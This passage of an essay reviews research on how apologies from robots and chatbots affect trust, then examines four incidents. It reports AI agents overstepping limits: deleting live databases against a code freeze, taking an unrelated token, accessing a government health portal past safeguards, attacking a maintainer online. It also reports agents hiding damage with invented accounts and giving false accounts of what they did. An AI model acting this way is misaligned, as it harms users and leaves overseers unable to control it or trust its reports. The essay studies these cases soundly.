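| Satisfaction | 4.64 | 2.16 | 2.46 | 2.68 | 2.36 |
| Would use it again | 4.61 | 2.66 | 3.06 | 2.99 | 3.12 |
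| Robot's competence | 4.01 | 2.99 | 3.27 | 3.16 | 3.20 |
| Liking for the robot | 3.34 | 3.40 | 3.72 | 3.31 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.81 | 2.84 | 3.01 | 2.85 | 2.79 |

Only the apology made the robot seem significantly more competent and likeable than saying "OK" did, and nothing the robot said after the mistake significantly raised trust. The mistake had lowered satisfaction by about 2.5 points. The free drink restored the most, 0.5 points, and the apology restored 0.3.

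The comparison with "OK" also favours the apology, because "OK" is a curt reply to someone holding the wrong drink, and the robot that apologised gave an explanation as well. The robots that offered a free drink or a choice gave the same explanation, so comparing the apology with those responses would be fairer, but Lee and colleagues tested each response only against "OK".

They also tested a warning. In about half of the stories with a mistake, the robot told Chris beforehand that it might have trouble telling Coke from other sodas. Average trust was 3.01 with the warning and 2.73 without it, a significant difference, and the warning also made the robot seem more competent and likeable. This comparison included more people, which makes a difference easier to detect. Still, a warning is more useful than an apology to someone deciding whether to rely on a robot, because it comes before the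 mistake. Magnus and colleagues recommend much the same for chatbots.

Before the story, participants answered questions about what they wanted from food service. Those who valued a good relationship with the waiter responded best to the apology, and thought little better of the free drink than of "OK". Those with a more practical view, who cared about efficiency and control, were most satisfied with the free drink. They tended to dislike the choice, which Lee and colleagues think may be because it meant more effort for the user. (Chris, with a bad knee, might reasonably not want to spend the afternoon teaching a robot to recognise Coke.)

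Lee and colleagues suggest that a robot could adapt its response to the customer, for instance by apologising to people who greet it and offering compensation to people who don't. But the two groups overlap, since 42 per cent of their sample scored high on both attitudes.

### Explanations and sympathy

Chatbots make mistakes that a drinks robot can't, such as inventing a source. *Who's Sorry Now*, which shares three authors with *Chatbot apologies*, tested which apologies people prefer for three kinds of chatbot mistake. The 162 participants read conversations in which a fictional user notices a mistake, then chose between two chatbot replies. Every reply said sorry and gave the same correction. Rote apologies included only that, while explanatory ones also gave a cause for the mistake and empathic ones also described how the mistake affected the user.

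| Mistake | Explanatory apology | Empathic apology | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong time for a booking | It didn't account for the time zone | The mix-up may have caused confusion and inconvenience | Explanatory |
| Suggests nursing or teaching to a woman who likes solving problems | Its assumption reflects stereotypes in its training data | Biased advice can limit people's choices unfairly | Empathic |
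| Cites an article that doesn't exist | It generates text from patterns and doesn't verify it | False references waste time and raise doubts about honesty | No clear preference |

For the booking, participants preferred the explanation to the sympathy, and both to the rote apology. For the careers advice, they preferred the sympathy, and the explanation did no better than the rote apology. Some thought the chatbot was making excuses by pointing to its training data. Others didn't think it had much to apologise for, and one wrote that Alice seemed "overly sensitive".

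The result for the invented article is the most puzzling, because participants regarded it as a serious mistake. The study suggests that people have no human example to compare it with. Few people make up a source that anyone can check, and fewer still apologise cheerfully when caught.

There may be a simpler reason. In the explanatory apology, the chatbot admits that it doesn't verify what it writes, then recommends another article. Anyone who took the explanation seriously would have grounds to doubt the second article too, and sympathy wouldn't remove those grounds. Answers to another question fit this reading. Participants were more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after the invented article or the biased advice.

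About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. Of those who chose a rote apology, 61 per cent liked it for being short and direct. Some of these people might have been happier with a correction without an apology, but the experiment couldn't show this because every reply contained one. Alice accepted whichever reply they chose with the same thanks.

People who enjoyed chatting with chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apologies. So were people who thought chatbots had less agency, meaning less ability to understand feelings, make plans or tell right from wrong. This suggests that sympathetic wording doesn't work only by convincing users that somebody cares about them. The second group may have enjoyed the wording without believing it, much as Mallory's account of make-believe suggests.

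People's preference for explanations also doesn't guarantee that chatbots will give good ones. In this experiment the researchers wrote the explanations. A chatbot's own explanations may be no more reliable than Gemini's reference to "a subconscious bias", and most users couldn't tell. A company that trained its chatbot to produce the apologies people like best would therefore reward plausible explanations whether or not they were true.

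### Taking the blame

Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, used an investment game to compare apologies in which an AI agent blamed either itself or an outside cause for its mistake. The 193 participants each made 40 choices about stocks, in five rounds of eight, with advice from the agent, which at some point let them down. The agent was human-like for some participants and machine-like for others.

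In one study, a human-like agent regained more trust when it blamed itself, while a machine-like agent regained more when it blamed something else. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* (2021) similarly reports that how well an apology, denial, explanation or promise worked after a robot co-worker's mistake often depended on how the robot looked.

Two other experiments favoured self-blame. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022) tested AI agents online with 37 people. Participants thought agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely were more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that shifted blame to others. A result from so few people needs support from larger studies, and *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) provides some. It tested how 512 participants responded to failures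 in online health consultations. Trust recovered more when the AI doctor blamed itself, when it offered emotional support and when it was human-like.

People may expect a colleague who admits fault to be more careful next time, but conclude that a machine that admits fault is broken. *I Believe AI Can Learn from the Error. Or Can It Not?* (2023) gives some support to this idea. It compared apologies in which an AI blamed itself or something else, among people with different beliefs about whether AI can change. Trust recovered most when people regarded the AI's abilities as fixed and the AI blamed an outside cause. That makes sense, because a flaw in a machine that can't learn will remain, whereas an outside cause may have gone away.

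Researchers choose the attribution to suit the experiment, so these studies show which explanation of a mistake restores trust, regardless of its actual cause. Suppose a machine-like investment program loses a client's savings because its model is bad. Kim and Song's results suggest that it would regain more trust by blaming the market than by blaming itself. That apology would fail Smith's benchmark on both facts and blame. A company could also make a poor adviser more human-like and have it accept blame, which could restore trust without improving its advice.

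### Apologies with something attached

A refund given with an apology leaves the recipient better off. It may also make the apology more believable, because someone who didn't mean it would have less reason to accept the loss. Most experiments with machines don't separate these two effects.

University of Central Florida's *The New Frontline* describes a study of customers who had dealt with robots in places such as hotels and airports. Their stated intentions towards the business were most favourable when a robot handled the problem and offered compensation, such as a discount or voucher, which the study calls an "economic apology". *Who's Sorry Now* summarises a 2023 study by Xinyi Zhang and others in which apologies with an acknowledgement and an explanation did more for trust and willingness to return than compensation alone, though compensation could bring more immediate satisfaction.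 Similarly, the free drink in Lee and colleagues' experiment raised satisfaction more than trust.

None of this shows that customers took the payment as a sign of sincerity. They may simply have liked getting a voucher, and the voucher wasn't the robot's own to give. Lee and colleagues warn, though they didn't test it, that combining an apology with compensation could backfire with people who value the relationship, because those people might find the payment manipulative.

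To separate the two effects, researchers would need a machine that loses something the customer doesn't receive, as the agents in Pereira and colleagues' game do when they give up points. If customers still thought its apology more sincere, the loss itself would have made the difference. But they would first have to answer Rosenstock's question about what counts as a real loss for a machine.

### After the third mistake

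Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan tested whether a robot can keep repairing people's trust after repeated failures. According to Innovation Toronto, their study, *Three strikes and you are out!*, paired 240 people with a robot co-worker and compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises. Robert said in a university announcement that trust could not be fully restored after three violations and three attempts at repair. Esterwood warned that a robot should master a task before trying to win back trust, or it may lose that trust for good.

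Esterwood is also concerned that people who have given up on a robot may never let it show that it has improved. Robert expects them to work around the robot, a second University of Michigan page reports, and says this could hurt their own performance and even lead to them losing their jobs.

Some of this loss of trust is reasonable. If a robot apologises for a mistake and then makes it twice more, people have reason to discount its apologies, just as they would with an offender who reoffends. It would be more worrying if every apology worked equally well, because that would mean people were ignoring the robot's record.

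The case of the improved robot is harder because its co-workers have heard three apologies and seen three failures, and they can't see that an engineer has since repaired its gripper. A fourth apology would sound like the other three. They would learn more if the engineer told them what she had changed and let them watch the robot do the job twenty times. An experiment with three failures can't show whether trust would return after months of good work, which is how people often regain it.

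### Whom people blame

Someone who doesn't blame a machine for a mistake may see little point in its apology. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared how people blame robots, humans and companies. In the study, 513 Americans read a story about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or an AI robot that could make its own decisions. In half of the versions, Jarvis knew about the pollution. The season was either dry, so that many people fell seriously ill, or so rainy that nobody was harmed.

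Jarvis's knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame. Participants blamed Jarvis much more for polluting the water knowingly than unknowingly, whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. They blamed the company about as much as the person, and the robot somewhat less in three of the four situations.

Participants were also about as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the employee did. Stuart and Kneer had expected them to prefer more careful wording when it was available, such as that the robot "had information" about the pollution, but they didn't. This counts somewhat against the view that people only pretend that machines know things, though the story stated as fact that the robot knew, and participants may just have accepted this.

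Oddly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. The difference was only just significant when the robot had known about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it hadn't, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that after real harm, people look for a human who is truly responsible, to make sure that somebody answers for it. If nothing bad has happened, people have less need of a culprit and can blame the robot freely.

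This is plausible, but participants could rate only Jarvis, so it is unclear whether they shifted blame to the farming company or the manufacturer, or simply assigned less blame overall. In *Who's Sorry Now*, participants rated how far chatbots control and are responsible for what they do at an average of 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 7. About 31 per cent explained their answer by referring to the people who make or use chatbots, and 39 per cent said that a chatbot is only a program.

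If serious harm does make people look past the machine, its apology will matter least to the victims who most need one. Kureha's objection is based on the assumption that the apology itself draws blame towards the robot and away from the people behind it. Jarvis never apologised, so the experiment doesn't test this. A new version could have the robot apologise in half of the stories and ask participants to divide the blame between the robot, its manufacturer and the farm.

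Stuart and Kneer accept that people's readiness to blame a robot doesn't prove that it deserves blame, but they think this readiness has practical consequences. If engineers used people's blame to train robots, and people blamed robots less after the robots caused serious harm, the robots could learn to prefer the riskier choice.

### Trust in a machine that hasn't improved

*AI Apology*, a review by some of the researchers behind Act-Assess-Apologise, examines work published between 2020 and 2023. To organise this work, it divides an apology into five elements: the offender, the offence, the recipient, the interaction between the two parties and the outcome. Kim and Song, for example, varied the offender by making it more or less human-like, and *Who's Sorry Now* varied the offence.

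The review's account of outcomes shows a weakness in these experiments. An apology can comfort the recipient, restore the offender's standing, and give the recipient information about how far to trust the offender in future. The first two usually make her think better of a machine, but accurate information may make her think worse of it. For example, a good apology from a reading app that misread a medicine label might tell the user not to rely on it for small print. If the apology worked, she would trust the app less, and an experiment that measured success by restored trust would count it as a failure.

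The review uses the term overtrust for trust that leads people to rely on a system more than they safely can, and a pleasant apology could easily cause it. Earlier research cited in the review found that apologies could make a robot likeable again while doing less to restore people's belief in its intelligence, so people don't always mistake likeability for competence. But in Lee and colleagues' experiment, although the robot was no better at telling Coke from Sprite, an apology made it seem more competent as well as nicer.

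The review also lists twelve components of an apology. Most, such as regret, an explanation or a request for forgiveness, can be put into words, but *demonstration* requires actually keeping the promises in the apology. In the review's example, a waiter who is looking at his phone spills coffee on a customer's book, then demonstrates that he meant his apology by replacing the book and putting the phone away. The stories about Chris and Alice end before the machine has another chance to make the same mistake, so participants had to rate the apology without this evidence.

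A good response to an apology is also very little evidence that the apology is sincere. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, the researchers set how sincere each apology would be. Agents that took the blame and gave apologies set to be more sincere got better ratings, although they had not been built to feel remorse.

Most of the failures in these experiments were small, and participants often only read about them. Someone who reads a story in which their drink order goes wrong has lost nothing, and may rate an apology quite differently from someone whose AI doctor has missed an illness. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently to real service. Ratings of trust, liking and preference also don't show what people would do, although participants in Kim and Song's game at least had to make choices.

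That game could also test whether an apology misleads people. After apologising, half of the advisers would give better advice and the rest would keep giving bad advice. If the apology helped people judge the advisers, they would come to follow the improved advisers more than the others. If it led them to keep following both groups equally, those with bad advisers would lose more money than if nobody had apologised.

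## Apologies after real incidents

Participants in these experiments had little or nothing to lose. Outside the laboratory, AI systems have done real damage, and sometimes the system, its maker or both later admitted it. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare.

### The Replit agent

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service in which an AI agent writes and runs software on request. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that after nine days he told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing. The agent then deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that he lost records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs adds that the agent had ignored eleven explicit instructions and tried to hide the damage by inventing about 4,000 user accounts.

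Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent admitted the deletion only when Lemkin pushed it. The agent called the deletion "a catastrophic error in judgment", which was fair. It also said it had panicked. A person might say the same in that position, but nobody has shown that anything like panic occurred in the model.

Its worst mistake was about the repair. The agent told Lemkin that the data was beyond recovery, and The Stack thought he seemed to believe it, although Replit's own documentation described a rollback that reverses database changes. Replit did recover the data. A victim who believes that nothing can be done has no reason to try, so this one false sentence could have made the loss permanent. (The documentation also warned that a rollback discards the conversation with the agent. Anyone who undid the damage that way would erase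 the admission too.)

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly. According to Leo's Lightbulbs, he refunded Lemkin, conceded that such a deletion "should never be possible" and promised to block the agent from live systems. His response is much closer to Smith's benchmark than anything the agent wrote, because he named a fault in the design and had the power to correct it. A company spokesperson later blamed "hallucinations", the usual term for false statements by language models. Hallucination may explain the invented accounts, but the agent could delete the database only because it had permission to do so.

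Lemkin had vowed never to trust the tool again, but SFist (2025) reports that he was still using it days later, after what he called "mega improvements". If those improvements changed his mind, he was responding to the product rather than to the agent's remorse.

### Nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 an agent in Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that mostly serves car rental firms. Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly says that Anthropic also operates Cursor.

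The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a version of the software for testing changes safely. When it found that a login credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token, a string of characters that works as a digital key, so it searched for one and found it in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent sent a single command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the live database was gone, apparently with its backups.

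Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given," and admitted that it had guessed instead of checking, run a destructive command that nobody asked for, and not read Railway's documentation.

The text that Crane published doesn't contain the word "sorry" or offer to repair anything, although Mallett's headline calls it an apology. It also doesn't mention the rental firms, whose customers were arriving on Saturday morning to collect cars that the firms had no record of. It resembles Zidane's statement about the head-butt, in which he admitted that the act was inexcusable but didn't apologise to the man he hit.

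The reply got the main facts right, and Crane confirms that the rules it cited are consistent with Cursor's instructions and his own. But it left out an important fact, the search for a token. A human employee who went through unrelated files, took a key meant for something else and used it to delete data would find that part the hardest to excuse. The reply also called the deletion irreversible, which turned out to be wrong.

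Gizmodo found it frustrating to read a chatbot "debasing and humiliating itself". The self-abasement also made the reply less accurate, because the chatbot took all the blame for an incident that was partly the fault of others.

Crane's version also needs correcting. He believed that the most recent recoverable backup was three months old, restored it, and spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that the company also kept backups offsite, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane had complained that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token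 didn't make it obvious which to choose.

Railway then changed its system so that customers can undo such deletions for 48 hours, as they already could on its website. In his post, Abdelwahab admits several weaknesses in the design but doesn't apologise for them. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), its reporter had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Only the agent had said outright that it did wrong, and it did nothing to get the data back.

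### The agent and the maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular library of code for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent with the account name MJ Rathbun sent him some code, which Willison (2026) describes as a minor potential performance improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an agent work for long periods without supervision. According to PC Gamer, Shambaugh turned the code down because matplotlib had set that task aside for human contributors.

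The agent researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word attack on its blog. 404 Media quotes the agent complaining that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accusing him of "gatekeeping". The agent posted again later the same day, 11 February. Longterm Wiki lists the second post as a truce or apology, and the post's web address includes the words "truce and lessons".

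A truce implies that both sides had been fighting, but Shambaugh had only declined some code. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent left the attack online after it apologised, although its posts contained obvious factual errors. Unlike the two coding agents, this one apparently had an easy way to make amends, since it ran its own blog and could presumably have removed or corrected the attack within seconds. An apology does little for the victim while the attack stays online.

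It isn't clear who or what prompted the apology. The agent's operator, who came forward anonymously about a week later, described making one remark, "you should act more professional", when the agent reported negative reactions. The agent may have been obeying that remark if it came before the apology, or responding to the criticism itself if the remark came afterwards.

The operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied having ordered the attack or read it in advance. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who thought the apology half-hearted. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack, which is one reason to doubt the apology. The operator also shared the "soul document", a plain-English file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that shouldn't stand down when it was right.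 The agent could edit this file, so it may have written some of it.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His evidence includes activity records that show the account working day and night for 59 hours; the attack came eight hours in. If the operator directed the attack, the operator was at least as responsible as the agent for the wrong the agent apologised for.

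The agent kept offering code to other projects for several days, and Shambaugh knows of no other attacks. Some of those projects presumably rejected its code, so this case comes closest of the four to meeting Maimonides's test. It is still weak evidence of reform, because the agent mentioned in a later comment that it had been instructed not to waste effort arguing with maintainers, and it may have behaved better for that reason. Shambaugh then asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped posting on GitHub, the site where it had submitted its code.

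Shambaugh could compare this with a human apology. The news site Ars Technica covered his story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the site published a statement. Shambaugh wanted a more specific explanation, but he thought the episode showed accountability working, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with and the site had a reputation to earn back. By contrast, he calls the agent "untraceable, unaccountable, and unburdened by an inner voice".

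### OpenAI in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model looking for answers during an evaluation got into a web portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and accessed statistics that weren't public. OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing its training records after other OpenAI agents had hacked the technology firm Hugging Face. It informed the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a publicly available email address (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

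At the United Nations later that month, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach. OpenAI apologised on 29 September. "We are sorry and working to do better in the future," it said, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The company also called the breach a new kind of incident and "an emerging global challenge", wording that makes the breach sound like something that happened to OpenAI.

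Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, was more direct at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" and that this "should not have happened". He also admitted a failure that was the company's own, so no model could have confessed to it. "Our response here was not good enough," he said of the delay, adding that OpenAI had learnt to inform people even when it had only partial information.

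OpenAI deserves some of the credit Smith gives to early confessions, because it reported the breach to a government that apparently didn't know about it. But it apologised publicly only after the prime minister had disclosed the breach.

It is still partly unclear whether OpenAI's account is accurate. OpenAI maintains that the model reached no personal health records, and Kwon described the breach as accidental. OpenAI surely didn't intend it, but "accidental" is an odd word when *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the model bypassed safeguards. A government taskforce is investigating and may be able to check both claims. Bot Mutiny mentions that OpenAI has notified Australia about a sixth government website. Smith wants an apology to name each harm separately, which is difficult while the company is still finding them.

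Nobody can undo the access, and none of these reports mentions compensation. Kwon instead said that OpenAI will notify the owners of affected systems immediately, give regular updates and monitor new models more closely during training. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says that reviewing its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day, though the company would need such a review for its own purposes even if it weren't sorry. Kwon's support for a law requiring companies to report breaches may matter more to Australians, because a government could enforce such a law.

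Kwon spoke with the company's authority, as the Mitsubishi executives did when they met James Murphy, and the company could properly be blamed for how it trained the model and how long it kept quiet. Some Australians may still feel that the wrong person apologised, because Sam Altman declined to attend.

### The four cases compared

The table applies four of Smith's elements to whoever admitted to the wrong in each case. A "doubtful" entry for standing reflects general doubts about whether present AI systems can be responsible for a wrong.

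| Who owned up | Accurate facts | Standing | Redress | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent | Right about the deletion, wrong about recovery | Doubtful | Replit recovered the data and gave a refund | Replit promised to separate the agent from live systems |
| Cursor's agent | Right about the deletion, silent about the token | Doubtful | Railway recovered the data | Railway made such deletions reversible for 48 hours |
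| MJ Rathbun | Left an attack with errors online | Doubtful | None | No known further attacks before it went offline |
| OpenAI | Admitted the access and the delay; a taskforce is checking | Yes, as the maker | No compensation reported | Promised faster warnings and closer monitoring |

In the two database cases, people did everything in the last two columns. Railway's change is the easiest reform to verify, since any customer can delete a test volume and see whether it comes back. But neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes a test that would show whether Cursor's agent would do the same thing again.

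The agents' admissions were therefore of little practical use to the people they had harmed. Railway would still have recovered the data if Cursor's agent had written nothing. OpenAI's apology did more because it committed the company, which will still exist next year and which Australia can question again.

### Blaming the model

Many commentators object to blaming the machine. *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (University of Sydney, 2026), about the Australian supermarket chain's shopping assistant, concludes that "accountability cannot be outsourced to an algorithm". Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), thinks an AI can no more take responsibility for the attack on Shambaugh than a typewriter can.

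People made the same complaint about PocketOS. A writer in The Orcasonian with almost forty years in the technology industry calls the loss "entirely a HUMAN failure", because PocketOS hadn't kept its test and live data apart. He or she also accuses Crane of telling the story to deflect blame. The Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that the developer gave the model access to the live system. By Crane's account he did so unknowingly, through a key he had left in a file. That makes him less culpable, but a person still gave the agent access, and the agent doesn't mention this in its confession.

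Even careful records can blur who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. The AI Incident Database lists the agent MJ Rathbun as one of its own deployers, alongside the unknown person who set it up. The agent argued along similar lines in a GitHub comment that Shambaugh reproduces. It objected to the claim that its operator was responsible, because a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, whereas an operator can only add a note to an agent's instructions. In fact, an operator can also switch the agent off. The agent also claimed that a boss who steps in only after misconduct is less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand, which is roughly backwards. A reader who took the comment seriously would conclude that nobody had done anything wrong, but Shambaugh rightly advises against reading much into it.

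However, a confession doesn't always protect the people behind a system. Crane published his agent's reply as evidence against Cursor, whose advertised safeguards had failed, and he spent even more of his post on Railway. The confession drew attention to those two companies and away from his own. What a confession hides seems to depend on who publishes it and why.

The best reason to ask an agent to explain itself is that its answer may help an investigation. Cursor's agent wrote that it had assumed a deletion in staging would affect only staging. Abdelwahab independently lists this kind of confusion as a common weakness of agents, so an engineer could reasonably respond by making the boundary between environments clearer. MJ Rathbun published its own configuration, and its soul document matched the operator's copy except for some missing lines at the end. This gives the operator's story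 some support, but not much, because the operator could also post to the agent's blog.

Yet an investigator who relied only on the agents' accounts would have made mistakes in both database cases. In Replit's case, he would have given up on recovering the data. In Cursor's, he would not have learned that the token had excessive permissions, and he might have rewritten the agent's instructions but left the token in place. OpenAI found its breach by reviewing records, and at the Sydney hearing Anthropic relied on a review of transcripts when it reported no unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its models. Since models' self-reports are still unreliable, investigators should start with the logs. If a company publishes an agent's explanation, it should also publish what permissions the agent had and who granted them.

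### How much is known about these cases

Four incidents can't show how often AI agents admit their mistakes or how accurate their admissions usually are, especially since these four became known because they made good stories. An agent that overwrites a file, notices, restores it and tells the user has done better than any of the agents in the table, but no newspaper would report it. Harm that an agent never admits may also go unreported if nobody discovers it.

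Much of the evidence also comes from one side. The Replit agent's words come from screenshots that Lemkin posted, and the Cursor agent's from Crane's transcription. Shambaugh could see the agent's public activity but not the operator's messages to it, and he can't verify what the operator told him. OpenAI described its own breach. Much of the press coverage repeats these accounts, so it adds less evidence than its volume suggests. The AI Incident Database holds five reports on the Replit case, for example, but articles about the same screenshots aren't independent evidence.

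Crane writes that he asked the agent why it did it, but he doesn't give his exact words, which makes the apology harder to interpret. Models apologise more readily under pressure, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that agents may say what they expect will appease a user. A calm question might have produced a drier answer, perhaps one that mentioned the token. The complete log would show how much of the confession was unprompted.
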